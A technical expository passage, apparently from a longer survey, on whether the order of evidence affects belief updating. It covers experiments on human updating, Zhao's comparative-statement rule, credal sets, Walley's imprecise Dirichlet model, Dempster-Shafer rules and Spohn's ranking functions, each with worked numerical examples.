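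The majority ignored order, but apparently not by using a divisible rule. Under any such rule, the current belief summarises all past evidence, a property Sarnoff calls *prior sufficiency*. To test it, Sarnoff later gave the same people a single card and a stated prior equal or close to a belief they had reached themselves. If only the current belief mattered, the answers would match, but after four cards, the last of which agreed with most of the cards, reports were higher than in the matching single-card problem by 6.9 points in the 0.6 version and 13.6 points in the 0.8 version. The majority group's beliefs were more extreme in the sequential task whatever the order of the cards.

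Sarnoff suggests that people look at the sequence as a whole instead of updating their last answer. In support, reports were 4 to 10 points higher when the same net evidence came with more cards, even after allowing for the different starting beliefs. Someone who recounts the cards each time will ignore order, because the count is the same in any order. The screen kept every earlier card visible, which makes recounting easy, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who have to rely on memory.

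Many people also prefer to go back to the original signals. In *Do Individuals Treat Their Posterior Beliefs as Sufficient Statistics?*, Kang, Agranov and colleagues (2026) gave 860 people similar problems and asked whether they would rather see their own previous answer or the original signals. Of those expecting a new signal, 68 per cent chose the signals, as did 60 per cent of a separate group who knew that none was coming. But 76 per cent of those in the first group who chose the signals would accept the correct Bayesian posterior instead. They seem to believe that one number can summarise the evidence but to distrust their own arithmetic.

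### Information without likelihoods

All of these rules assume that a person knows how probable each result is under each hypothesis. Zhao's *Pseudo-Bayesian updating* gives an example where this assumption fails. Alice believes that a new virus is less contagious than SARS, but then sees her neighbour, a respected doctor, taking precautions as strict as those of the SARS years. She never considered how likely this was, so she has no likelihoods to use, but she can still take the precautions to mean that catching the new virus is at least as likely as catching SARS.

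Zhao studies updates on statements of the form "A is at least as likely as B", using three axioms. *Stationarity* requires that a statement the person already believes changes nothing. *Reduction* requires the person to ignore the possibilities that A and B share. *Exchangeability* requires that two statements give the same final belief in either order if they are *orthogonal*, meaning that they neither reinforce nor contradict each other. Roughly, the possibilities that one statement compares must lie entirely inside the other's A, entirely inside its B or entirely outside both.

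Zhao's axiom restricts the updating rule by requiring updates to commute only for orthogonal pairs. Zhao notes that it resembles de Finetti's exchangeability, but exchangeability is a condition on a person's joint probabilities for data, and Alice has no probabilities for the statements she might come to accept.

Under the three axioms, a person who hears that A is at least as likely as B, contrary to their beliefs, moves probability from B to A, keeps the proportions within each, and leaves all other probabilities unchanged. If A has probability zero, they condition on B being false. Ordinary conditioning is therefore a special case, because learning an event E for certain is equivalent to learning that the impossible event is at least as likely as "not E".

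The axioms don't determine how much probability to move. Zhao's *conservative rule* moves just enough to make A and B equally likely, which minimises the KL divergence that averages log(old/new) over the old beliefs. Jeffrey's rule minimises the KL divergence in the other direction, which averages log(new/old) over the new beliefs. Using that version here would also change the probabilities of possibilities outside A and B.

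Suppose someone thinks a die is fair and learns that 1 is at least as likely as 3, 4 and 5 together. The conservative rule raises the probability of 1 from 1/6 to 1/3, lowers 3, 4 and 5 to 1/9 each, and leaves 2 and 6 at 1/6. Suppose the person also learns that 3 is at least as likely as 4 and 5 together. This comparison involves only outcomes on one side of the first, so the two statements are orthogonal. In either order, 1 ends at 1/3, 3 at 1/6, and 4 and 5 at 1/12 each.

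Order matters when statements conflict. Suppose a person assigns three possibilities probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, then hears that the second is at least as likely as the third and that the first is at least as likely as the second. Under the conservative rule, hearing the statements in that order gives 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, while the opposite order gives 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375. Both results violate the statement heard first. Zhao calls this *recency bias* and finds that repetition may reduce it. If the person hears the two statements alternately, each update still violates the other statement, but by less each time, and all three probabilities approach 1/3 whichever statement came first.

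## Does order matter when belief is a set of probabilities?

Everyone in the examples so far has had one probability for each proposition. Sometimes a person's evidence is too thin to support just one. Daniel Ellsberg gave the standard example in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single assignment of probabilities fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more probable than black and the second requires the opposite.

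Both choices make sense for someone who allows for every mixture and judges each bet by its worst case. Red has a chance of 1/3 in every mixture, while black may have no chance. "Black or yellow" always has a chance of 2/3, while "red or yellow" may have only 1/3. We can represent this person's belief by a *credal set*, a set of probability functions, here one for each mixture. The smallest probability that any member assigns to a proposition is its *lower probability*, and the largest is its *upper probability*. For black these are 0 and 2/3.

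Betting prices give another reason to use a set of probabilities. De Finetti identified a person's probability for an event with the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if it happens. *Exchangeable lower previsions* (De Cooman, Quaeghebeur and Miranda, 2008) follows the statistician Peter Walley in allowing a gap between the highest price at which someone would buy a bet and the lowest at which they would sell it. For a bet on one event, these two prices are the lower and upper probabilities. At prices in between, the person may be undecided.

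### Updating every member

Walley's *generalised Bayes rule* conditions every member of the set on the evidence and takes the new bounds from the results:

lower P(H | A) = the smallest value of P(H and A) / P(A) among the members.

The upper probability is the largest such value. Economists call the same procedure full Bayesian updating.

If every member gives "A and B" a positive probability, the rule commutes. Conditioning a member P on A and then B, or on B and then A, gives P( · | A and B). The final set and all its bounds are therefore the same in either order, and the same as after learning "A and B" at once.

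The rule in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Pires, 2002) drops any member of the set that gave the evidence a probability of zero. Updating on A and then B still gives the same result as updating on B and then A, as long as at least one member remains, because a member remains after both updates exactly when it gives "A and B" a positive probability.

The range of probabilities can widen whatever the evidence turns out to be, an effect called *dilation* that Gong and Meng (2017) examine in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*. Suppose you toss a fair coin without looking at it, and you know that an unrelated event B has a probability somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9. A friend tells you whether the coin and B "match", meaning that either the coin landed heads and B happened, or neither did. If they match, a member of the set that gives B probability p now gives heads probability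 p, so your probability for heads spreads from exactly 0.5 to the range 0.1 to 0.9. It spreads to the same range if they don't match. Dilation doesn't make the order of the evidence matter. Once you know that the two match and that B happened, you are certain of heads, whichever you learned first. If you learned about B first, your probability for heads stays at 0.5 until you hear that they match.

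### Carrying only the bounds

A credal set can be large, so it is tempting to store only the lower and upper probabilities and update those. Fagin and Halpern (2013), in *A new approach to updating beliefs*, give a formula for doing this when the lower probabilities form a belief function, a type of lower bound that comes from assigning weight to sets of possibilities:

lower P(H | A) = lower P(H and A) / [lower P(H and A) + upper P(not H, and A)].

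The formula is exact for one update, but repeated updates with it don't commute.

An urn holds two red balls, two blue balls and six that are green or yellow. At least two of those six are green. Someone draws a ball, and you learn that it isn't yellow and that it isn't green. Red and blue are equally likely however many of the six are green, so the probability of red should end at exactly 1/2.

| Probability of red | "Not yellow" first | "Not green" first |
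|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| After one report | 0.2 to 0.333 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| After both, keeping the whole set | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After both, keeping only the bounds | 0.375 to 0.625 | 0.333 to 0.667 |

After "not yellow", red and blue each have a probability between 0.2 and 0.333. Every member of the set still gives them equal probabilities, but the bounds also allow red to be at 0.2 while blue is at 0.333. The formula uses that combination for the next lower bound, which gives 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.333) = 0.375. In the other order, the bounds after one report are wider, so the error is larger.

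Fagin and Halpern trace the failure to the same kind of loss. Their example is the set of all probability functions on three points that give the first two points equal probabilities between 1/4 and 1/2. The bounds preserve the range but not the equality. In the urn, no information is lost until the first update, because the original bounds determine the bounds on any conditional probability. Jaffray (1992) shows in *Bayesian updating and belief functions* that this is typical. Even when a belief function fully describes the original set, the updated bounds describe the updated set only under stringent conditions.

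You can avoid the problem in the urn example without storing the whole set of probabilities if you keep the original bounds and a list of everything you have learned. Applying the formula once to the original bounds, with "neither yellow nor green" as the evidence, gives 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.5.

### Keeping only the members that predicted best

The generalised Bayes rule never rejects a member of the set for giving the evidence a low probability. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* studies a *maximum-likelihood rule* that keeps only the members that gave the evidence the highest probability, and conditions those on the evidence.

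The three prisoners problem shows how different the two rules are. One of the prisoners a, b and c, picked at random, will be pardoned. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the others who will be executed, and the jailer truthfully says "b". If a is to be pardoned, the jailer could have named either b or c, and a doesn't know the chance α that he would name b. Given the answer, a's chance of a pardon is α / (1 + α), so the generalised Bayes rule gives a range from 0 to 1/2. The answer "b" had probability (1 + α)/3, which is highest when α = 1, so the maximum-likelihood rule gives exactly 1/2. This amounts to assuming that the jailer names b whenever he can. Fagin and Halpern, who get the same answer from Dempster's rule of conditioning, call this way of updating somewhat unnatural.

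Under the maximum-likelihood rule, the order of evidence can affect the result. Suppose a forecaster has two weather models and no view about which is better. A is "the barometer falls" and B is "the sky clouds over".

| | P(A) | P(B) | P(A and B) | P(rain given A and B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.9 |

If the forecaster learns A first, only model 1 remains, because it gives A a probability of 0.6 and model 2 gives it 0.5. When the sky then clouds over, there is no other model left to compare, and the forecaster ends at a 20 per cent chance of rain. If the forecaster learns B first, only model 2 remains, and the chance of rain ends at 90 per cent. Under the generalised Bayes rule, the range is 20 to 90 per cent in both orders. These results stay the same if the set also includes every mixture of the two models, since a mixture's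 probability for the evidence lies between those of the models.

Learning A first leaves the forecaster with model 1, which gave "A and B" less than a seventh of the probability that model 2 did. A single update on "A and B" would have kept model 2. A single update doesn't always agree with one of the two orders, though. If we add a third model with P(A) = 0.55, P(B) = 0.6 and P(A and B) = 0.5, learning A first still keeps model 1 and learning B first still keeps model 2, but learning both at once keeps model 3.

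### When the maximum-likelihood rule does commute

Order makes no difference if every member of the set that gives "A and B" its highest probability also gives A and B, separately, their highest probabilities. Updating on A then B, on B then A, or on both at once then keeps exactly those members. The weather models don't meet this condition because model 1 gives A its highest probability, while model 2 gives "A and B" its highest.

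Some credal sets guarantee that the final bounds agree for all evidence. Suppose the set contains every probability function that respects certain lower bounds, and that the bounds satisfy

lower P(E or F) + lower P(E and F) ≥ lower P(E) + lower P(F)

for all E and F. Mathematicians call such bounds *two-monotone*. Pires notes that every belief function has this property. According to Augustin and Schollmeyer (2021), in *Comment*, so do the bounds used in robust statistics to describe data that come mostly from a known distribution, with a small share that could come from anywhere. Augustin and Schollmeyer use a lemma about nested events, where each event implies the next. For a two-monotone set, a single member gives all of the events in such a chain their upper probabilities at once.

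The lemma is enough to prove that the bounds don't depend on order. Take any hypothesis H. The events "H and A and B", "A and B", and A are nested, so some member gives all three their upper probabilities. That member survives an update on A and then one on B, and no surviving member can give H a higher probability. The upper probability of H is therefore

upper P(H and A and B) / upper P(A and B).

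The formula treats A and B alike, so the opposite order gives the same answer. The same argument applied to "not H" shows that order does not matter for the lower probability either. *Dempster-Shafer Updating and Additivity of the Core* (Kajii and Ui, 2004) gives a short proof that, for belief functions, the maximum-likelihood rule is equivalent to Dempster's rule of conditioning. Fagin and Halpern note that Dempster's rule is commutative.

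### A softer cut-off

Augustin and Schollmeyer also discuss a compromise between the two rules. It keeps every member whose probability for the evidence is at least some fraction (the cut-off) of the highest. A cut-off of 0 gives the generalised Bayes rule, and a cut-off of 1 gives the maximum-likelihood rule.

With a cut-off of 0.2, the weather forecaster keeps both models after learning A. Model 1 then gives B a probability of only 0.1, against 0.9 for model 2, and is dropped, so the chance of rain ends at 90 per cent. In the opposite order, model 1 passes both tests, with 0.2 against 0.7 for B and then 0.3 against 0.64 for A, so the chance of rain ends as a range from 20 to 90 per cent. The forecaster can avoid this by keeping every model, along with the probability it gave to all the evidence so far, and applying the cut-off only when an answer is needed. This works because the probability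 a model gives to all the evidence doesn't depend on the order in which the evidence arrived.

People want some way of rejecting members because someone who starts in complete ignorance may otherwise learn nothing from the evidence. Suppose your credal set contains every possible prior for a coin's chance of heads. Under the generalised Bayes rule, your probability for another head still ranges from 0 to 1 after a hundred heads in a row, because some members started out almost certain that the coin favours tails and still are. Under the maximum-likelihood rule, a single head leaves only the member that is certain the coin always lands heads, and that member can't be conditioned on a tail if one follows.

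Pires nevertheless defends updating every member, arguing that a cautious person wouldn't reject a probability function without being sure that it is wrong. Hill (2022), in *Updating confidence in beliefs*, proposes a rule that keeps the conditional beliefs a person is most confident in and gives up others. Both standard rules are special cases, but Hill's framework avoids their trouble with complete ignorance.

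### Exchangeable sets

So far, order has meant the order in which someone learns fixed facts. To ask whether the order of the values themselves matters, we need a version of exchangeability for credal sets, and Walley proposed two candidates. De Cooman and colleagues call any uncertain payoff a *gamble*, and permuting a gamble means applying it to the data in a different order.

- A person's beliefs are *permutable* if the highest price they would pay for a gamble is always the same as the highest price they would pay for the permuted one.
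- Their beliefs are *exchangeable* if they would always be willing to swap a gamble for the permuted one, in return for any payment, however small.

For a single probability function, the two conditions are equivalent. For a credal set, exchangeability is stronger, because it holds if and only if every member of the set is exchangeable.

Suppose you know that one of three tosses used a trick coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the other two used a fair coin, but you have no idea which toss used the trick coin. Your credal set has three members, one for each possible position of the trick coin. The probability that only toss 1 lands heads ranges from 0.025 to 0.225, as does the probability that only toss 3 does, so you would set the same prices for bets on either outcome. But you wouldn't swap the first bet for the second in return for a tiny payment, because the swap has an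 expected loss of 0.2 if the trick coin was used on toss 1. De Cooman and colleagues describe the difference as one between "symmetry of evidence" and "evidence of symmetry".

Under the generalised Bayes rule, permutability is enough to ensure that forecasts do not depend on the order of past values. Swapping two past positions maps the credal set to itself, so the bounds on the next item stay the same. In the example, the probability of heads on the third toss is between 0.5 and 0.9, whether the first two tosses were heads then tails or tails then heads. Under exchangeability, each member's own forecast is also unaffected by order.

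The maximum-likelihood rule can depend on order when it is applied to one item at a time, even if the set is exchangeable. For the drawer with a fair coin and a coin that lands heads three times out of four, suppose the credal set has one member certain of each coin. If a head comes first, the rule keeps only the member certain of the biased coin, and a later tail can't restore the other. If a tail comes first, the rule keeps only the member certain of the fair coin. After one head and one tail, the chance of heads is therefore 3/4 if the head came first and 1/2 if the tail did.

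De Cooman and colleagues prove counterparts of the representation theorems for single probability functions. An exchangeable credal set for a finite sequence amounts to draws without replacement from an urn, with imprecise beliefs about what the urn contains. For an infinite sequence whose items take finitely many values, the counterpart of de Finetti's theorem says that

lower expectation of f = lower expectation of M(θ),

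where f is any gamble on the first n items, θ is the list of chances of each value, and M(θ) is the expected payoff of f if the items are independent draws with those chances. One set of beliefs about θ works for every n.

Their proof uses the fact that M(θ) is always a polynomial. For n tosses of a coin, the probability of s heads is a polynomial in θ, and every polynomial of degree n or less is a weighted sum of these probabilities for s = 0 to n. Beliefs about the number of heads in n tosses, for every n, therefore determine the lower expectation of every polynomial in θ. The theorem determines beliefs about θ only up to these lower expectations.

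### Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model

Walley's *imprecise Dirichlet model*, published in 1996, is an exchangeable credal set that can learn from a state of near-ignorance. For a coin, its members are all the priors Beta(sm, s(1 − m)), where m can be any number between 0 and 1 and s is a fixed positive number, usually 1 or 2. The value of m is the member's initial probability of heads. After h heads in n tosses, that member gives the next toss a probability of heads of (h + sm) / (n + s). Letting m run from 0 to 1 gives the bounds

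lower = h / (n + s), upper = (h + s) / (n + s).

They depend on the data only through the counts. The table uses s = 2 and the same tosses as the earlier example, which used a single Beta(2,2) prior.

| Chance that the next toss is heads | Tosses 1, 0, 1 | Tosses 1, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any toss | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| After one toss | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 to 1 |
| After two tosses | 1/4 to 3/4 | 1/2 to 1 |
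| After three tosses | 2/5 to 4/5 | 2/5 to 4/5 |

With more than two possible values, the same formulas hold for each value, with h as the number of times it has occurred.

The model starts with the widest possible range for the probability of heads on the next toss, but the range narrows as tosses accumulate because its width is s / (n + s). After 200 heads in 300 tosses, the range is 0.662 to 0.669. With the set of all priors, the range couldn't narrow because the set included priors whose predictions no amount of data would change. Fixing s excludes those priors, since every remaining prior gives its starting value the weight of only s tosses.

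Unlike the bounds for the urn of coloured balls, the bounds on the probability of heads on the next toss are also enough for later updating. If s is 2 and the current range is 2/5 to 4/5, it follows from the width, 2 / (n + 2) = 2/5, that there have been three tosses, and from the lower bound that two of them were heads. If the next toss is a head, the range becomes 3/6 to 5/6.

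## Does order matter for belief functions and ranking functions?

A set of probability functions gives each proposition a lower and an upper probability. *Dempster–Shafer theory*, which Arthur Dempster began in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer set out in a 1976 book, uses similar pairs of numbers to describe how strongly evidence supports a proposition, though many of its users don't assume that a true probability lies between the two. *Ranking theory*, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed in 1988, replaces probabilities with whole-number grades of disbelief. In both theories, the order of uncertain evidence matters under some rules but not others.

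### Evidence as weights on sets

A car left the scene of an accident, and it was red, blue or green. A witness says it was red. You think there is a 60 per cent chance that the witness is reliable, in which case the car was red. Otherwise you learn nothing from the statement. With a probability function, you would have to divide the other 40 per cent among the three colours. With a *mass function*, you can leave it undivided, assigning 0.6 to "red" and 0.4 to the whole set "red, blue or green".

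In general, a mass function m gives non-negative weights, adding up to one, to non-empty sets of possibilities. Two further numbers follow from it:

bel(A) = the total mass of the sets that lie inside A

pl(A) = the total mass of the sets that overlap A.

The function bel is the *belief function*, and pl is the *plausibility*. Here bel(red) is 0.6 and pl(red) is 1, while "not red" has belief 0 and plausibility 0.4. The belief of 0 means only that nothing yet supports "not red".

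### Dempster's rule of combination

A second witness, whom you consider 50 per cent reliable, says that the car wasn't red. This report puts a mass of 0.5 on "blue or green" and 0.5 on the whole set. Dempster's rule multiplies the masses for each pair of sets, one from each report, and assigns the product to their overlap.

| | Blue or green: 0.5 | Whole set: 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Red: 0.6** | Contradiction: 0.30 | Red: 0.30 |
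| **Whole set: 0.4** | Blue or green: 0.20 | Whole set: 0.20 |

The witnesses can't both be reliable, so the rule discards the 0.30 and divides the rest by 0.7. The result is 3/7 on "red", 2/7 on "blue or green" and 2/7 on the whole set, so red has belief 0.43 and plausibility 0.71. As a formula,

m(D) = (1/N) × Σ m₁(A) m₂(B), summed over all pairs whose overlap is D,

where N is the total for the pairs that do overlap. If none do, the rule gives no answer.

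To see why order doesn't matter, leave out the division by N at first. Swapping two reports changes neither the overlap of A and B nor the product of their masses, so the rule is commutative. Now add a third report. Whether one combines the first two reports first or the last two, the mass on D is

Σ m₁(A) m₂(B) m₃(C), summed over all triples whose overlap is D.

So the rule is also associative. Normalising scales every mass by the same factor, so doing it at intermediate steps does not change the result if one also normalises at the end. *Evidence as Opinions of Experts* (2013) accordingly calls the normalisation essentially irrelevant.

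Dempster's rule also multiplies fixed numbers, as Field's rule does for odds. Let q(A) be the total mass of the sets that contain A. The overlap of two sets contains A exactly when both sets do, so the combined q(A) is proportional to q₁(A) × q₂(A). For a single colour, q is the plausibility. The first witness gives red, blue and green plausibilities of 1, 0.4 and 0.4, and the second gives 0.5, 1 and 1. The products are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, and dividing by 0.7 gives 0.71, 0.57 and 0.57.

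*Visions of a generalized probability theory* (2018) calls the logarithm of the normalising constant the *weight of conflict* between two belief functions. When several reports are combined, the conflict at each step can depend on their order, but the total does not, because the product of the constants is the same in every order.

### Hearing the same witness twice

Dempster's rule is meant for distinct bodies of evidence. The chance that both witnesses are reliable is 0.6 × 0.5 only if their reliabilities are independent. Combining the first witness's report with itself breaks this condition. The mass on the whole set falls to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so belief in red rises from 0.6 to 0.84, and ten repetitions would raise it to about 0.9999. This is Garber's tablecloth problem again, with the same solution. A repeated statement adds no evidence, so all its mass should go on the whole set, which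 leaves beliefs unchanged.

Pearl collected examples in which Dempster's rule gives counterintuitive results. Shenoy (1991), in *On Spohn's Rule for Revision of Beliefs*, attributes most of them to dependent evidence. *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (2015) objects that two pieces of evidence about the same thing are never independent, because both depend on the truth about it. It rejects the rule, noting that if two sources agree on how biased a coin is, combining their reports with the rule would imply a much stronger bias.

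If two sources each put 0.8 on heads and 0.2 on tails, Dempster's rule gives heads 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94. That is wrong if both sources are reporting the coin's known chance of heads. It is reasonable if they are separate clues to how one toss landed, each four times as likely if it landed heads, because a Bayesian who started at even odds would also reach 16:1, or about 0.94. The clues only have to be independent given how the toss landed. The rule is therefore not always wrong, but users must check what the masses mean before applying it.

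### Learning something for certain

*Dempster conditioning* combines a belief function with a report that puts all its mass on one set E. Each old mass moves to the part of its set that lies inside E, and the rule then normalises. In terms of plausibilities,

pl(A | E) = pl(A and E) / pl(E).

Dempster conditioning is a case of Dempster's rule, so it commutes. For the urn of red, blue, green and yellow balls, learning "not yellow" and "not green" puts red at exactly 1/2 in either order, whereas Fagin and Halpern's formula gave a different range for each order. But the intermediate beliefs can be questionable. After "not yellow" alone, Dempster conditioning puts red at exactly 0.2, as if all six balls of uncertain colour were green.

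The two rules can differ widely after a single update. Suppose a witness who is 90 per cent reliable says that the car was red or blue, and a camera then shows that it wasn't blue. Dempster conditioning moves the 0.9 mass from "red or blue" to "red", so red has belief 0.9. Fagin and Halpern's formula gives red a range from 0 to 1. Dubois and Prade (2013), in *Updating with belief functions, ordinal conditional functions and possibility measures*, say that updating of this kind amounts to "oblivion rather than learning".

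The wide range has a reason, though. Suppose most local cars are blue, some are green and hardly any are red. If the witness was right, the car was probably blue, so learning that it wasn't should lower your trust in the witness. Fagin and Halpern's bounds allow for this, while Dempster conditioning leaves your trust at 0.9. Fagin and Halpern's rule suits someone who uses belief functions as bounds on an unknown probability. Dubois and Prade reply that a belief function can measure certainty without an underlying probability.

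They also discuss a *geometric* rule, bel(A | E) = bel(A and E) / bel(E), which keeps only the masses on sets inside E. It also commutes, because keeping the sets inside E and then those inside F leaves the sets inside both. But it is undefined for the car, because no mass lay inside "red or green". In the three prisoners problem, as Diaconis and Zabell point out, prisoner a's chance of a pardon is 0 under this rule, against 1/2 under Dempster conditioning.

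### Jeffrey's rule as a case of Dempster's

Shafer showed in 1981 that Dempster's rule can reproduce any Jeffrey update, but the target probabilities can serve as the masses only if the cells start out equally probable. Diaconis and Zabell describe the construction as if the targets could be used directly. In the example where the probability of rain rises from 0.4 to 0.8, combining the prior with masses of 0.8 on rain and 0.2 on no rain gives rain a probability of 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73. This keeps the probabilities conditional on each cell fixed, as Jeffrey requires, but misses the target of 0.8.

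To reach the target, one has to divide each cell's target probability by its current probability, as in the conversion to virtual evidence. Scaling the results to add up to one gives masses of 6/7 on rain and 1/7 on no rain. *Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization* (2013) notes that many belief functions would reach the target, such as one with 5/6 on rain and 1/6 on the whole set. All of them depend on the current probability, which an earlier update may have changed, so Dempster's rule may combine different reports in the two orders.

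### Giving priority to the newer evidence

Dubois and Prade consider it a fault that Dempster's rule treats old and new information alike. They propose conditioning on each set in the new report separately and averaging the results, with the new masses as weights:

bel*(A) = Σ m₂(E) × bel₁(A | E), summed over the sets E in the new report.

Dempster's rule normalises once, after taking all the products, as Pearl's method does, whereas this rule normalises for each E before averaging, as Jeffrey's rule does.

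*Jeffrey's rule of conditioning generalized to belief functions* (Smets, 2013) gives the new evidence even more priority. The new evidence assigns masses to the cells of a partition, or to unions of cells, and the revised beliefs must agree with it exactly on those sets. The old beliefs determine only how each new mass divides among smaller sets. If the new evidence covers every proposition, the old beliefs have no effect.

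The table shows the final masses for the two car witnesses under each rule.

| | Red | Blue or green | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster, either order | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Dubois and Prade, "red" first | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Dubois and Prade, "not red" first | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Smets, "red" first | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Smets, "not red" first | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |

If no set in one report contradicts a set in the other, Dubois and Prade's rule agrees with Dempster's, so order matters under their rule only when the reports conflict. Under Smets's rule, the later witness's report replaces the earlier one, which would be strange when both witnesses saw the same car. Smets restricts the rule to evidence that specifies what the revised beliefs must be, and says that it doesn't cover unreliable information.

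Smets gives two versions of the rule, one based on geometric conditioning and the other on Dempster conditioning. Suppose your masses are 0.2 on "blue", 0.3 on "red or green" and 0.5 on the whole set, and the new evidence puts 0.7 on "not red" and 0.3 on the whole set. The geometric version gives all of the 0.7 to "blue", the only set with prior mass that lies inside "not red". The Dempster version divides the 0.7 in the ratio 2:3:5 among "blue", "green" and "blue or green", so belief in blue is only 0.14.

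Ma, Liu, Dubois and Prade argue in *Bridging Jeffrey's Rule, AGM Revision and Dempster Conditioning* that revision is asymmetric by nature, and that one should keep a reliable input and change the old beliefs as little as possible. Their rule reduces to Dempster's when the input is strongly consistent with the old beliefs. If the source is less reliable, they note, one can *discount* its report and still combine symmetrically. Discounting moves part of a report's mass to the whole set, which is how the witness's 60 per cent reliability entered the car example.

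According to *Reasoning with random sets* (2024), the rule of Ma and colleagues doesn't preserve the old conditional beliefs. Zhou, Wang and Qin, in *Belief-Kinematics Jeffrey's Rules in the Theory of Evidence*, define two rules that do, again one based on geometric conditioning and one on Dempster conditioning. They prove that each is the only rule that satisfies the new constraint and preserves its own kind of conditional belief. All of these rules impose the newer report's values, so none of them commutes in general.

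### Ranking functions

Spohn wanted a theory of plain belief, which a person either has or lacks. As Shenoy explains, neither of the obvious probabilistic definitions works. Belief can't be probability 1, because conditioning never lowers a probability of 1, and people stop believing that it is snowing when they look outside and see that it isn't. It can't be a probability above some threshold either, because two propositions can each pass the threshold when their conjunction doesn't. Belief functions have the first problem too, since no further evidence lowers a belief of 1.

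A *ranking function* κ gives each possibility a whole number from 0 upwards, its degree of disbelief, and at least one possibility has rank 0. The rank of a proposition is the smallest rank among its possibilities. You disbelieve a proposition if its rank is above 0, and believe it if its negation has a rank above 0. Conditional ranks come from subtraction:

κ(B | A) = κ(A and B) − κ(A).

Huber (2013), in *Belief Revision II*, explains a rank as the number of independent, minimally reliable sources it would take to make you give up your disbelief.

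Evidence for a proposition A can change ranks in two ways, which Huber matches with Jeffrey's and Field's rules for probabilities.

- *Fix the final rank.* Spohn's rule moves the possibilities in A together until the lowest has rank 0, and those outside A until the lowest has rank n.
- *Fix the shift.* Shenoy's rule adds n to the rank of every possibility outside A, then subtracts a constant from all the ranks so that the lowest is 0.

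*Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable* (Goldszmidt and Pearl, 2013) gives an example about a party. If Mary goes, Bill will almost certainly stay at home, so "both go" has rank 5 and the other three possibilities have rank 0. Mary turns out to be very well dressed, which is evidence of strength 3 that she is going. Then someone has a strong hunch, also of strength 3, that Bill is going.

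| | Start | Final rank fixed, Mary first | Final rank fixed, Bill first | Shift fixed, either order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both go | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Only Mary goes | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Bill goes | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Neither goes | 0 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

If the evidence fixes the final rank, hearing about Mary first leaves you believing that only Bill will go, and hearing about Bill first leaves you believing that only Mary will go. (The paper gives "Mary goes" a final rank of 3 in the first case, but its formula gives 2.) If the evidence fixes the shift, the two reports balance in either order, and you believe only that exactly one of them will go.

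Shifts commute for the same reason Field's multipliers do, with addition in place of multiplication. Each piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to each possibility's rank, and subtracting a constant changes all the ranks equally.

Goldszmidt and Pearl use the example to distinguish two kinds of report. A type-J report gives your new degree of belief "all things considered", and a type-L report gives the change that the evidence would justify with "nothing else considered". If the person with the hunch about Bill knows nothing about Mary, the hunch is type L. If they have already taken into account everything you know, it is type J, and it is reasonable to replace your earlier belief. But reversing two type-J reports may not describe a possible course of events, because a speaker who knew about Mary's dress when speaking second may not have known about it when speaking first.

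Shenoy makes the same point with a weather report. You have no view about whether it is snowing. The radio says that it is, and you believe it to degree 1. Then you look out of the window and believe to degree 1 that it isn't. Applying the same two final ranks in the opposite order would leave you believing that it is snowing, but Shenoy calls that result meaningless in the story. The strength of each piece of evidence is the change in rank it produces, which is 1 for the radio and 2 for the window. Those two shifts give the same result in either order. Lange's two looks at the jellybean would do the same if each look kept its own Bayes factor.

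Type-L reports also have a practical advantage, because they let us apply shifts one at a time. Fixing several final ranks at once requires choosing a rank for every combination of the propositions, and twenty propositions have over a million combinations. The shifts must come from separate evidence, though, because combining a ranking function with itself doubles every rank.

### Where ranks differ from probabilities

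Ranks resemble probabilities because they can be read as orders of magnitude of probability. Goldszmidt and Pearl read a rank of n as a probability of the same order of magnitude as εⁿ, where ε is a very small number. Multiplying probabilities then becomes adding ranks, so a Bayes factor becomes a shift. Adding probabilities becomes taking the smallest rank, because the largest term in a sum of different powers of ε outweighs the others. The rules that commute in all three theories therefore combine fixed contributions from each report by multiplying or adding, and normalise at the end.

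The approximation discards many small probabilities that could matter together. In a lottery with a million tickets, one of which must win, each ticket will almost certainly lose. Someone who believes that each ticket will lose, and so gives each "this ticket wins" a rank of 1, must also give "some ticket wins" a rank of 1 and believe that nobody will win. Goldszmidt and Pearl accept this drawback of a theory in which believing two things always means believing both together.

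Taking the smallest rank also makes it easier for updates with fixed final ranks to commute. *Parallel Belief Revision* (2013) says that Spohn's updates commute when the two propositions are independent. Shenoy quotes a different sufficient condition from Spohn, which some dependent propositions also meet. It requires "A and B", "A and not B" and "B and not A" all to have rank 0, however high the rank of "neither A nor B". Suppose the two pieces of evidence in the party example had been that Mary is staying at home and that Bill is staying at home, each with a final rank of 3 for going. In either order, "neither goes" would end at rank 0, "only Mary" and "only Bill" at 3, and "both go" at 11.

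The order of the two updates does not matter here, even though Mary's and Bill's plans are not independent and both updates change beliefs. With probabilities, this could never happen for two yes-or-no propositions if all four combinations are possible and the probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1. It happens here because a proposition's rank depends only on its least disbelieved possibility. The dependence between the two plans shows up only in the rank of "both go", which is never the lowest rank in any proposition that the updates use.

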